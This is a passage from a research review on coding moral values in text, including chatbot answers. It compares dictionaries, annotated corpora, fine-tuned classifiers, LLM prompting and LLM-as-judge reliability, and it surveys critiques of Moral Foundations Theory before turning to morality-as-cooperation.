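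SemAxis weights every listed word equally when placing the axis, although "murder" is surely a better indicator of harm than "slap". The "vec-tionary" (from "vector" and "dictionary") instead fits the axis to the crowd-sourced weights of the eMFD. Each eMFD word's target score s is its weight for the foundation, with a minus sign if its sentiment score is negative. For example, a word with a care weight of 0.40 and a negative sentiment score has a target of −0.40. A program then searches for the axis that minimizes the total squared error, Σ (s − cos θ)², over all the words in the eMFD.

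Once it has the axis, it can score any text in three ways:

- **Strength** is the average of |cos θ| over the words, ignoring the sign.
- **Valence** is the average of cos θ, so it shows whether virtue or vice dominates.
- **Ambivalence** is the variance of cos θ, which is high when a text contains both.

Suppose the four words of a short post score 0.4, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.3 on the care axis. The valence is 0, as it would be for a post unrelated to care. But the strength is 0.3 and the ambivalence is 0.095, which is consistent with a post that weighs migrants' lives against a threat to the neighbourhood.

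The vec-tionary's developers had 3,473 people compare pairs of tweets about COVID-19, and used the results to rank 2,000 tweets for each foundation. The vec-tionary matched these human rankings more closely than the eMFD did for care, loyalty and authority, with no significant difference for fairness and sanctity. In one comparison for care, overlap with the human ranking was 0.12 for the eMFD and 0.16 for the vec-tionary on a scale from 0 to 1, so both were still far from it. The vec-tionary also ignores word order, so "nobody is harmed" still moves a text's score towards harm.

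### The annotated corpora and how far people agree

A classifier learns from texts that people have already labeled. For moral foundations, researchers have relied mainly on three collections:

- The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus contains about 35,000 tweets on seven topics, such as Black Lives Matter and the 2016 US election. According to Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, 23 trained annotators worked on it, and each tweet has labels from three to eight of them.
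- Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, collected 16,123 comments on American politics, French politics and everyday life. At least three trained students labeled each comment. They coded equality and proportionality separately, and used "thin morality" for moral judgments that fit no foundation.
- The news collection reuses the passages that crowdworkers highlighted for the eMFD. Nguyen and colleagues cut the articles into 34,262 sentences and gave a sentence a label if any part of it fell within a highlight.

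In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) report agreement between annotators using PABAK, a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%. For yes-or-no labels, PABAK equals twice the raw agreement minus one, so a value of 0.52 means that two annotators gave the same answer 76% of the time.

| Foundation | Reddit comments | Tweets | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
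| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Loyalty | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Sanctity | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

The high Reddit figures for the binding foundations are misleading. A majority of annotators marked purity in only 323 of the 16,123 comments, or 2%, and PABAK, like raw agreement, tends to be high when a label is that rare. Trager and colleagues found that ordinary kappa was low for most foundations. On the tweets, Ren and colleagues used another chance-corrected measure and found the weakest agreement for authority, loyalty and purity. Human labels are therefore least reliable for the three foundations that matter most for detecting political slant.

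Annotators also disagreed about whether a text had any moral content at all. PABAK for that question was 0.34 on tweets and 0.38 on Reddit, so two annotators gave different answers for almost a third of the texts.

To test a classifier, researchers usually merge these conflicting labels into one "true" label, and the merging rule makes a large difference. Trager and colleagues used the majority label. Nguyen and colleagues counted a foundation as present if at least one annotator had marked it. Under their rule, 9.8% of the comments in a slightly larger version of the Reddit corpus count as expressing sanctity, about five times the share under majority rule. If a classifier perfectly reproduced the "at least one" labels, about four in five of its sanctity labels would therefore be wrong when checked against the majority labels.

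Some of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between annotators. Ren and colleagues gave a classifier an extra layer that learns how each annotator of the tweets tends to label. It predicted individual annotators' labels with an average F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary classifier. A simpler version that learned only how readily each person uses each label reached 0.67. Carelessness alone would not have produced a pattern for the extra layer to learn.

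Researchers can raise agreement between annotators by letting them talk to each other. The two people who labeled the Portuguese tweets in *MFTCXplain* agreed more after a discussion cleared up some misunderstandings of the task. But discussion may also lead one annotator to adopt the other's view. The coding guide of *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a Chinese counterpart to the Twitter collection, warns against fabricating agreement because no one can determine objectively whether a moral code is accurate.

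### Fine-tuned classifiers

Fine-tuning means training a language model further on labeled examples after it has learned general patterns of language. Nguyen and colleagues built Mformer, a classifier made of five copies of a small language model called RoBERTa, one for each foundation. They fine-tuned it on most of the 87,135 texts in the three collections. Each copy gives a text a score between 0 and 1 for its foundation.

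The classifier's AUC on texts held back from training was between 0.83 and 0.85 for every foundation. It was highest on tweets (0.91 for authority) and lowest on news sentences (0.71 to 0.75). MoralBERT is a similar classifier with separate labels for virtues and vices.

These figures are for new texts of the same kind as the training texts. Trager and colleagues tested BERT, another small language model, on kinds of text it had not been trained on. The table gives the F1 scores.

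| Foundation | Trained and tested on tweets | Trained on tweets, tested on Reddit | Trained and tested on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Fairness | 0.82 | 0.34 | (split in two) |
| Loyalty | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Authority | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

The drop for fairness is partly artificial, because the Reddit annotators coded equality and proportionality instead. The other drops are harder to explain this way. In *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) attribute such losses to overfitting, in which a classifier adapts too closely to its training texts. For example, a hashtag may be a good sign of fairness in tweets about Black Lives Matter but doesn't help classify an answer about dividing an inheritance. Even within the Reddit corpus, F1 for authority was 0.51 on American politics and 0.20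 on French politics.

A chatbot's answer differs from a tweet in length, tone and subject, so a classifier's F1 score on tweets is a poor guide to how well it will code chatbot answers. The Moral Integrity Corpus, a set of moral rules of thumb that people derived from chatbot replies, provides a closer test. Mformer's AUC on it was between 0.65 and 0.75. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that careless labeling in the corpus explains much of the drop in performance.

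Replacing a dictionary with a classifier can change a study's findings. Nguyen and colleagues repeated an earlier analysis of Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. In posts about family and marriage, every foundation except fairness had appeared prominent with the MFD 2.0 dictionary, but only loyalty did with the Mformer classifier. In other studies the choice matters less. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used both a dictionary and Mformer to score the reasons that language models gave for their decisions, and found consistent patterns. Running both takes little extra work, and a researcher who gets different results should find out why before reporting either.

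### Prompting a model for labels

Researchers can also give a general-purpose language model written instructions instead of training a classifier. Chen and colleagues found that asking for all five foundation labels in one prompt, a method they call MoVa, works much better than asking about one foundation at a time. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, F1 on Reddit comments rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity.

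To find out why, they went back to asking about one foundation at a time, but told the model which labels the combined prompt had produced for the other four:

authority label = h(text, care label, fairness label, loyalty label, sanctity label)

Here h stands for the model's yes-or-no decision. This arrangement, known in machine learning as a classifier chain, raised F1 by 0.09 to 0.29 over the plain single questions, about as much as the combined prompt did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses the connections between labels. Seeing the other categories may also clarify the limits of each one. A model asked only about authority might answer yes to any mention of the police, but it may be less likely to if it can put the text under care or fairness. Adding definitions, examples, dictionary words or a request for reasons brought no significant further gain.

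The prompt did especially well on unfamiliar kinds of text. Chen and colleagues compared it with Mformer and with a version of GPT-4o-mini that they had fine-tuned on 30,000 of Mformer's training examples. They tested five foundations in each of four new datasets, and the plain prompt did best in 12 of the 20 cases. Fine-tuning on only 50 or 300 examples often made the model worse, especially for loyalty and sanctity. But Mformer still beat the prompt on tweets, Reddit comments and news. So a researcher with a few hundred labeled chatbot answers would probably do better to use them to test a prompt than to train a classifier.

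Adding a category to a prompt also requires no new training data. When Chen and colleagues added liberty to the prompt, the model made one error on the Moral Foundations Vignettes, for an F1 of 0.97. The vignettes are an easy test, though, since each is written to describe a clear violation of one foundation.

Prompting needs a capable model. Trager and colleagues prompted two models with 8 billion parameters, and neither exceeded an F1 of 0.25 for authority, while fine-tuned BERT reached 0.40. Even the much larger GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B scored below 0.35 on the moral labels in *MFTCXplain*. That task was harder, with separate labels for ten virtues and vices, and tweets in four languages, about half of them hate speech. Newer models have replaced all of these and may well do better, but researchers will still test them against human labels that contain the same disagreements.

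### Adding cooperation scores to a classifier

*Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) introduces CHARM, which aims to make a fine-tuned classifier perform better on new kinds of text. It builds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and uses three kinds of information besides the foundation labels: the words human annotators highlighted as their reasons for a label, whether a text is hate speech, and scores for the seven categories of morality-as-cooperation, a rival theory of morality.

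CHARM takes its cooperation scores from a dictionary. For each of seven categories, it multiplies the strength of the signal in a text by how positive its tone is. It then learns how much weight to give each of the seven results for each of ten moral labels, which are a virtue and a vice for each foundation.

The table shows the AUC of CHARM and the other coders. The first three rows cover the kinds of text Fu and Rizoiu trained CHARM on.

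| Text | MoralBERT | Mformer | MoVa prompt | CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Reddit comments | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| News | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Debate arguments | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Rules from chatbot replies | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Vignettes | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

CHARM outperforms Mformer on everything except tweets, although it used only 30% of the training examples from the three shared collections. It does slightly worse than the prompted language model on the rules derived from chatbot replies, which are the texts most relevant to studies of language models.

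When Fu and Rizoiu removed the cooperation scores, F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.43 on debate arguments and from 0.67 to 0.50 on the vignettes. Removing either of the other two kinds of information lowered F1 less on both. The cooperation scores evidently help predict the foundation labels people assign, which isn't surprising, since the cooperation scheme has its own categories for group loyalty and deference to superiors. The result doesn't show that either theory describes morality better, and an unrelated dictionary might have helped too.

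CHARM's use of a cooperation dictionary complicates comparisons between the foundations and cooperation schemes. If a researcher codes a model's answers for foundations with CHARM and for cooperation with the same dictionary, the two profiles will match to some extent simply because the dictionary's scores went into both. A fair comparison needs a foundation coder built without the cooperation scores.

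### Modelling the coders' mistakes

Skorski and Landowska avoid having to choose between majority rule and the "at least one" rule. Their method treats the true label of a text as unknown and estimates it together with the error rates of each annotator:

P(true label is k) ∝ (how common k is) × (for each annotator, the chance of the label they gave if k is true)

For example, suppose 10% of texts express authority. Each of three annotators notices it in half of those texts and marks it by mistake in 5% of the rest. If one of the three marks a text, the probability that it expresses authority is 24%. If two mark it, the probability is 85%. A mark from a more careful annotator counts for more. If the only person to mark the text does so by mistake in just 1% of texts that don't express authority, the probability is 61%.

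Skorski and Landowska applied this to more than 100,000 texts from the three collections, each time adding Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 4 Maverick as another annotator. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of true cases found and the share of other texts left unmarked. On average, the models missed fewer true cases than people did (19.4% against 52.7%) but wrongly marked more of the other texts (16.1% against 10.1%).

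A coder with high balanced accuracy can still misjudge how often a value appears, which matters to anyone who wants a profile of a model's values. When labelling tweets for care, Claude missed only 7.2% of true cases but wrongly marked 35.8% of the others. If a fifth of the tweets really express care, Claude would report it in 0.2 × 0.928 + 0.8 × 0.358, or 47% of them. The average human annotator missed half of the true cases but made few false alarms, and would report 15%. That is much closer to the true 20%, even though the annotator's balanced accuracy is lower.

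A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the total:

true share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

With Claude's figures, this gives (0.472 − 0.358) / 0.570, or 20%. But the rates have to come from the same kind of text as the text being coded. If the false positive rate on chatbot answers were 0.30, the true share would be 27%.

The estimate that people miss half of all moral content is also open to doubt, because the method infers the truth from the labels themselves, including the language model's, and assumes that annotators err independently. Skorski and Landowska had an expert review some of the texts in which a model saw much more moral content than the annotators did, and the expert sided with the model in most cases. Some of their published examples are less convincing. One Reddit comment condemns a therapist for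 telling a client's secrets. No annotator marked it as moral, which looks like an oversight, but Claude assigned it all five foundations. Claude chose sanctity because the comment treats confidentiality as sacred, but this stretches a category that the theory ties to bodily and spiritual contamination.

The models did less well at deciding whether a text was moral at all. On Reddit text, DeepSeek and Llama had balanced accuracies of 68% and 62%, compared with 75% for the average annotator. Many chatbot answers have no moral content, so this weakness could make a profile show a good deal of moral content that isn't there.

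### When one language model codes another

Researchers who use a language model as a coder often check its labels against those of a second language model. Agreement between the two is strong evidence that the labels are reliable only if the models make their mistakes independently. They may not, because language models learn from much the same text and go through similar training.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task for which 100 people had labeled each item. Kohli worked out how many independent votes the panel was worth:

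effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, nine models are worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Panels of people were worth roughly twice as many votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, with ten models worth about 3.5 independent ones. It also found that changing the model family or the style of prompt did not remove the shared errors.

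Unlike those two studies, *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) used moral labels. People and models gave verdicts on 500 short moral cases and, in some tasks, chose the principles behind each verdict from a list of ten that included harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict in 88% to 89% of cases.

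The principles matched much less well. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap as the number of principles that two coders both chose, divided by the number that either chose. If one picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and truthfulness, the overlap is 1/3. In everyday moral cases, the average overlap was 0.69 between the three leading models, 0.42 between people, and 0.35 between people and models. The last figure also includes four smaller models. A researcher who checked one of the leading models against another would therefore get a much better impression of its labels than one who checked it against a person.

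The models shared a tendency to choose respect more often than people did, and truthfulness and promise-keeping less often. In a separate task, people and models judged excuses, such as a driver claiming not to have to pay cash at a toll booth because the car is stolen. The three human annotators and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the annotators classified it as irrelevant to the toll, while every model classified it as morally wrong.

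The study has limits as a test of coding. Five annotators from Central Europe supplied all the human labels, and a different group might have overlapped more with the models. The participants were also explaining their own verdicts, whereas a coder has to identify the reasons in someone else's text. If anything, the problem could be worse when a model codes model-written text. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that cancelling on a friend would be disrespectful, where most people would have talked about a broken promise. A second and a third model that favour the same vocabulary will readily accept respect as the reason. They are right about the wording, but if the researcher wants to know whether the chatbot gives weight to promises, all three models could overlook the broken promise.

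Human coders are the obvious check on a model's labels, but their expertise matters. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), three experts and two student assistants judged whether each of 150 passages was moralizing. The experts agreed most with one another, and the models' labels were closer to the students' than to the experts'. A researcher who validates a model coder against briefly trained students may therefore overestimate how well it applies the scheme. It would be safer to have at least two people who know the scheme well label a sample of the chatbot answers without seeing the model's labels, and to report both their agreement with each other and their agreement with the model.

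## Problems with Moral Foundations Theory itself

The word lists, classifiers and prompts described so far all rely on the foundations, which psychologists have disputed for years. Nearly all the evidence comes from people's answers to questionnaires, so it bears only indirectly on coded text. Some of the objections matter much more for coding than others.

### How many factors lie behind the answers

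Factor analysis is a way of explaining why people who agree with one questionnaire item tend to agree with certain others. The analyst assumes a few hidden dimensions, called factors, and estimates each item's loading, which is roughly its correlation with a factor. If two items depend on the same factor with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6, they should correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If they depend on different factors, the prediction also includes the correlation between those factors:

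predicted correlation = (loading of first item) × (correlation between factors) × (loading of second item)

Suppose the first item is about loyalty and the second about authority. If the two factors correlate at 0.5, the items should correlate at 0.21. If the factors correlate at 0.98, the items should correlate at 0.41, almost the same as for a single factor, so there is little reason to keep two factors.

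An analyst can let the answers suggest the factors, or decide in advance which items belong together and check how well the predicted correlations match the real ones. Two measures of the match recur in this debate. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model's errors with those of a model in which no item is related to any other:

CFI = 1 − (misfit of the model) / (misfit with all items unrelated)

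The usual minimum is 0.95. The other measure, RMSEA, is a kind of average error that allows for the model's complexity, and its usual maximum is 0.06.

The five-factor model of the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has never fitted people's answers well. The questionnaire's developers tested it on 34,476 people, mostly from Western countries, and five factors fitted better than the alternatives they tried. But *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) points out that the comparative fit index (CFI) was only 0.824. In that paper's own sample of 2,039 people in the United Kingdom, five factors again fitted better than two, but the CFI was only 0.724, compared with 0.699 for two.

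CFI is a harsh standard here because moral items correlate only weakly with one another. Given the figures for the British sample, a five-factor model with an acceptable RMSEA of 0.05 would still have had a CFI of only about 0.87. This partly defends the questionnaire, but the five-factor model also failed on RMSEA in this sample, at 0.074.

The five-factor model had more serious problems when researchers gave a 20-item short form to 8,055 students in 27 countries. They first tested the standard five factors in nine of the countries. In all nine, at least one estimated correlation between two foundations was above 1, which is impossible and usually means that the model has too many factors. Even when they steered the analysis towards the intended factors, only 10 of the 20 items had their highest loading on the right one. The researchers suggested that the short form may measure only two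 things, concern about harm and concern about social order, according to *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire* (Harper and Rhodes, 2021).

*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, a 2019 analysis of 30 societies, came to the opposite conclusion. Zakharin and Bates list its CFI as 0.94 for both Western and non-Western participants, which is close to the standard, but they note that it used only the relevance half of the questionnaire. The analysis also sorted the societies into just two blocks, which Atari and colleagues criticize as too crude. Five factors could fit each block reasonably well and still fit particular countries badly.

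The MFQ has two question formats, relevance and agreement, and a person's answers within each format tend to be somewhat alike whatever the topic. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed answers from 464,229 people and found that the model fit much better once it allowed for the two formats. In the British sample, the CFI rose from 0.724 to 0.839. A good part of the misfit therefore comes from how the MFQ asks its questions and is not evidence against the foundations, but the rest still needs an explanation.

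### Three factors, or seven

Harper and Rhodes favour fewer factors. They gave 428 British people the MFQ and nine items on liberty. A statistical check pointed to five factors, but two had only two or three items each, so they kept the other three and called them traditionalism, compassion and liberty. Traditionalism draws mainly on loyalty, authority and sanctity, and compassion on care and fairness.

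In a second sample of 322 people, the three-factor model had a CFI of 0.77, hardly better than the 0.73 of the original five foundations. It rose to 0.87 after Harper and Rhodes removed the items that fitted worst, which left 18. The five-foundation model had to account for all 30 of its items, so 0.87 against 0.73 isn't a fair comparison. (The survey of earlier models by Zakharin and Bates originally listed this result as a five-factor model, an error they fixed in Zakharin and Bates (2024), *Correction*.)

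The correlations between the foundation scores in this second sample make a better case for fewer factors. Loyalty and authority scores correlated at 0.73. Random error in the scores pulls such a figure down, and one can allow for it by dividing by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, here 0.74 and 0.79:

0.73 / √(0.74 × 0.79) ≈ 0.95

The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.93 between care and fairness. On these figures, a British respondent's concern for loyalty predicts their concern for authority almost exactly. By contrast, no binding foundation correlated with care or fairness at more than 0.27 before the correction.

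Zakharin and Bates instead added factors. They built their model on one half of the British sample and tested it on the other. The table shows the CFI after each addition.

| Model | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Five foundations and two question formats | 0.843 | 0.828 |
| Plus a binding and an individualizing factor | 0.901 | 0.883 |
| Plus two more foundations | 0.918 | 0.901 |
| Plus a factor running from left-leaning to right-leaning answers | 0.950 | 0.936 |
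| Plus a general tendency to give high ratings | 0.963 | 0.956 |

The result is usually described as a seven-foundation model. Care and fairness are unchanged. Loyalty splits into loyalty to country and loyalty to "clan", meaning family and community. Sanctity splits into a religious part, covering chastity and God's approval, and a part about disgusting or unnatural acts. But the two new foundations raised the CFI by less than 0.02 in either half, and most of the improvement came from the other additions. The evidence for seven foundations over five is therefore weaker than the good overall fit suggests.

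The table also partly supports Moral Foundations Theory (MFT). The theory predicts that the foundations fall into a binding and an individualizing group, and adding those two groups produced the largest single gain in both halves. The full model also fit well in three further samples, mostly of Western adults, with CFIs between 0.964 and 0.971. Among 452 Chinese students the CFI was 0.932, below the standard. The model has 13 factors for 30 items, which makes it far too complex to use as a coding scheme.

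### The reply in the MFQ-2

Atari and colleagues, who include Haidt and Graham, accept much of this criticism. They acknowledge that the MFQ's fit fell well short of the usual thresholds and that its scales were often unreliable, especially outside the West. They wrote 116 new items for the MFQ-2 and cut them down over several rounds with participants in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then gave the remaining 50 items to 3,902 people in 19 other countries and dropped 14 that loaded on more than one factor.

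The remaining 36 items fitted six factors with a CFI of 0.979, which later papers tend to quote. That figure comes from an analysis that pooled all the countries and allowed every item to load on every factor. When Atari and colleagues tested the six factors across the separate countries, the CFI was 0.896 and the RMSEA 0.052. They call this a good fit. It is clearly better than most results for the old questionnaire, but the CFI is still below the 0.95 standard.

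The case for splitting fairness is stronger. Equality and proportionality scores correlated at 0.21 on average, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. In many countries, people's concern for equality is nearly independent of their wish to see hard work rewarded, which is a further reason to code the two separately.

The loadings also show that some scales are narrower than their names. The three loyalty items with the highest loadings (0.70 to 0.83) are all about one's country. An item about loyalty within a sports team loaded at 0.10 on loyalty and 0.36 on authority. The three strongest equality items are all about everyone having the same income or amount of money. A person's MFQ-2 loyalty score therefore mostly measures patriotism, while a coder would also apply the loyalty label to a chatbot's advice to stand by a friend. A researcher who compares a model's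 coded answers with people's MFQ-2 scores may be comparing different things under the same name.

Purity remains the weakest scale. The statement that the body should be treated like a temple loaded more strongly on authority (0.37) than on purity (0.21). Comparing countries is also difficult, because people with equal concern for purity may answer differently depending on where they live. Atari and colleagues checked how often an item's baseline differed between countries and took 25% as the acceptable limit. Purity exceeded it at 39.5%, and loyalty barely met it at 24.6%. They advise caution in comparing countries on purity. The same caution applies to claims that a model's purity score matches one country better than another.

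### Tests in Türkiye and Ghana

*Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 in the Turkish context* (2024) reports an excellent fit for the MFQ-2's six factors in a roughly representative sample of 1,099 people in Türkiye. This is good evidence for the revision because the researchers were independent of the team that made it and Türkiye was not among the countries used to choose the items.

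The Turkish study also compared the MFQ-2 with the questionnaire for morality-as-cooperation (MAC), the rival theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. The MFQ-2 explained more of the differences between people on the study's other psychological variables, but the MAC questionnaire better predicted how people behaved when real rewards were at stake, such as how generous or cooperative they were. The tasks favoured MAC somewhat because they measured cooperation, and tests of obedience or religious observance might have given different results. Still, generosity is moral behaviour on anyone's account, and the researchers conclude that the MFQ-2's weak link to behaviour limits what we can learn from it.

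In *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025), Wild, Fobi and Möhring re-analysed answers from 1,049 trainee teachers at one university in Ghana. They found the six foundations robust, but found only weak support for grouping them into an individualizing and a binding factor. This sample may not represent Ghana, but the result fits an earlier comparison that Atari and colleagues describe. In the United States, answers about care and fairness formed one linked group and answers about loyalty, authority and purity formed another, while in Iran all the foundations were densely connected.

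The boundary between individualizing and binding foundations has also moved. Wild and colleagues, following other recent work, count proportionality as a binding foundation. The original scheme treated rewarding people by merit as part of fairness, an individualizing foundation.

### Items that touch several categories

A questionnaire normally counts each item towards one category. If an item relates to two, some of the correlation between those categories comes from the item's wording. Chen and colleagues looked for such items by running three questionnaires through MoVa, their labelling prompt. The third covers the ten basic values proposed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, achievement and tradition.

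| Questionnaire | Categories | Items with more than one label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFQ | 5 | 4 of 30 | 13% |
| MAC | 7 | 12 of 42 | 29% |
| Schwartz values | 10 | 17 of 40 | 43% |

MoVa also gave every item its intended label. The MFQ did best of the three questionnaires, so overlap is not a problem specific to MFT. Chen and colleagues suggest that separate items become harder to write as the number of categories grows. This seems right, but three questionnaires are limited evidence.

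These counts show how a language model labels the items, and people's answers may follow a different pattern. One of the four flagged MFQ items is the statement that fair treatment should be the leading principle when the government makes laws. MoVa labeled it as fairness and, with almost equal confidence, as authority. But among the 428 British people whom Harper and Rhodes studied, agreement with this item was practically unrelated (a loading of −0.08) to the traditionalism factor, on which the main authority items loaded. MoVa appears to have labeled the item as authority because it mentions the government, but people who agree with it aren't expressing deference to authority.

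The opposite error can also occur. The wording of the sports-team item doesn't suggest authority, but people's answers grouped it with authority. A model's audit is an easy way to find items that may need rechecking, but only human answers can show whether an item measures two things.

Chen and colleagues also used language models to reword some of the flagged items, and the results need checking too. The models suggested replacing the MAC item that people are sometimes entitled to take things they need from others with one that taking someone's belongings without permission is wrong. The new wording removes the overlap with reciprocity, but it also reverses the item's direction and drops the idea of need that made the question difficult.

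### Do the foundations shape politics or follow it?

According to MFT, people become liberal or conservative partly because they weigh the foundations differently. Smith and colleagues (2017) and Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) dispute this. Zakharin and Bates summarize these studies as finding that people's foundation scores are not stable over time, and that they reflect political attitudes instead of causing them.

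To test whether the foundations shape ideology, researchers need to question the same people more than once. If they do shape it, foundation scores should help predict later ideology even among people who began with the same political views. Hatemi and colleagues found that ideology predicted later foundation scores, but foundation scores didn't predict later ideology. They also found that political orientation was more stable than foundation scores.

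The usual loyalty items are about one's country, and conservatives score higher on them. Harper and Rhodes describe an experiment in which Voelkel and Brandt (2019) asked about loyalty to a labour union instead and found that liberals often endorsed it. Part of the link between loyalty and conservatism may therefore come from the choice of group. The MFQ-2 hasn't removed this problem, since its strongest loyalty items are also about country.

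In the theory's defense, Atari and colleagues cite earlier work in which foundation scores predicted people's positions on "culture war" issues even after controlling for ideology, age, gender and religious attendance. The scores evidently contain information that a left-right label lacks. But predicting one attitude from another doesn't show which came first.

The scores may also look unstable because the questionnaire is unreliable. Harper and Rhodes list reliabilities from earlier studies that run as low as 0.39 for fairness and 0.24 for loyalty. If a scale has a reliability of 0.5, two measurements a year apart will correlate at only about 0.5, even if the concern it measures never changes. A noisy score also predicts other things poorly, including later ideology. Analysts can correct for this, but they need a model of the questionnaire that fits, and such a model has been hard to find.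 The evidence still favours Hatemi and colleagues on the causal question, though it is weaker than it would be with a better questionnaire.

In studies of language models, it is often unclear whether a model's moral profile explains its political slant. If a model leans left and puts care and fairness first, both could just as well result from the same training, and the profile may be little more than a second measurement of the slant. Testing loyalty to a union, a church and a country separately would help researchers distinguish a general indifference to loyalty from a dislike of patriotic examples.

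### The claim that the foundations are innate

According to Zakharin and Bates, Smith and colleagues also found no evidence that foundation scores are heritable. This counts against the idea that genes make people conservative by making them care more about authority. It counts less against the claim that the foundations themselves are innate, because heritability concerns differences between people. Having two hands is innate, but genes explain few of the differences in how many hands people have, because accidents cause many of them. Similarly, everyone could be born ready to care about loyalty and then learn from their surroundings how much weight to give it.

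Haidt and Joseph originally described the foundations as modules, mental mechanisms that each respond to a certain kind of social situation with a flash of feeling. The philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland objected in 2011 that this claim had too little support from genetics and neuroscience. They also questioned why these five concerns rather than others should count as foundational.

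Haidt and Joseph replied that their critics were using stricter definitions of innateness and modules than they were. By "innate" they mean organized in advance of experience, which doesn't require identifying the genes or brain circuits involved. Graham and colleagues added in 2013 that one can accept the theory without accepting modules at all. This makes the theory easier to defend but harder to test, since almost any pattern of cultural variation is compatible with an innate first draft that experience can rewrite.

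Atari and colleagues give five criteria that the theory's founders use to identify a foundation: it should be common in people's judgments of others, trigger automatic feelings, appear in many cultures, show signs of innate preparedness and fit an existing evolutionary explanation. These criteria only partly answer the charge that the list of foundations is arbitrary, because other concerns, such as ownership, honesty and honour, might meet them too. The founders also have not applied them very strictly. The main evidence for treating equality and proportionality as separate foundations is that adults answer questions about them differently, which does little to show that either is innate. Other psychologists hold that people moralize all these concerns only because they see harm in violating them, and dispute whether bizarre scenarios like the one with the frozen chicken test purity at all.

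### Which objections matter for coded text

A researcher can label a passage "loyalty" without settling whether the moral foundations are innate modules or even statistically distinct. "You owe it to your team to stay" appeals to loyalty even if everyone who is moved by it also respects authority. The label does need a clear definition and coders who agree on how to apply it. The low agreement between annotators on the binding foundations is therefore a more serious problem for coding text than a poor comparative fit index (CFI).

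The factor studies matter when a researcher adds labels together. A "binding" score treats loyalty, authority and sanctity as parts of one thing, and the evidence for this is good in Britain and the United States but weak in Ghana and Iran. The score also depends on whether the researcher counts proportionality as binding. The invented figures below show the percentage of answers in which two models appeal to each concern.

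| | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Proportionality | Binding score without proportionality | Binding score with proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Model B | 5 | 8 | 2 | 25 | 15 | 40 |

The same answers give Model A the higher binding score under the original grouping and Model B the higher score under the newer one. Reporting the foundations separately is safer. A researcher who still wants a single score should first check that the labels are correlated in the texts being studied, because correlations found in human questionnaires may not hold in a language model's answers.

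Separate reporting also carries a risk, because readers may take each label for a separate motive. If a model appeals to authority in 20% of its answers and to loyalty in 5%, a researcher can fairly report that it talks more about rules and superiors than about teams and nations. The percentages alone don't establish that it has a motive of deference distinct from group loyalty, given that the two were nearly interchangeable in Harper and Rhodes's second sample. To make that claim, the researcher has to vary the question, as in the case of the hospital clerk. For example, the model could advise an employee whose manager wants one thing and whose teammates want another, then do so again with the two wishes swapped. If the advice follows the manager both times, the model is treating authority and loyalty differently.

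## Morality as cooperation

The theory of morality-as-cooperation (MAC) bases its categories on problems of cooperation rather than on intuitions. Its main proponent, the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry, holds that morality is a collection of solutions, some evolved and some invented, to recurring problems of cooperation in human social life. A concern gets its own category if biologists or game theorists can identify a distinct problem that it solves. MAC therefore explains its choice of categories better than Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) does, provided that the link between each problem and its category is sound.

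### Seven problems and their solutions

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, derive seven categories. The first comes from the biology of relatives. A gene that makes its carrier help a relative tends to spread if

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for helping a brother spreads if the brother gains more than twice what the helper loses. Natural selection should therefore have left people inclined to look after their families, and MAC predicts that they will call this morally good.

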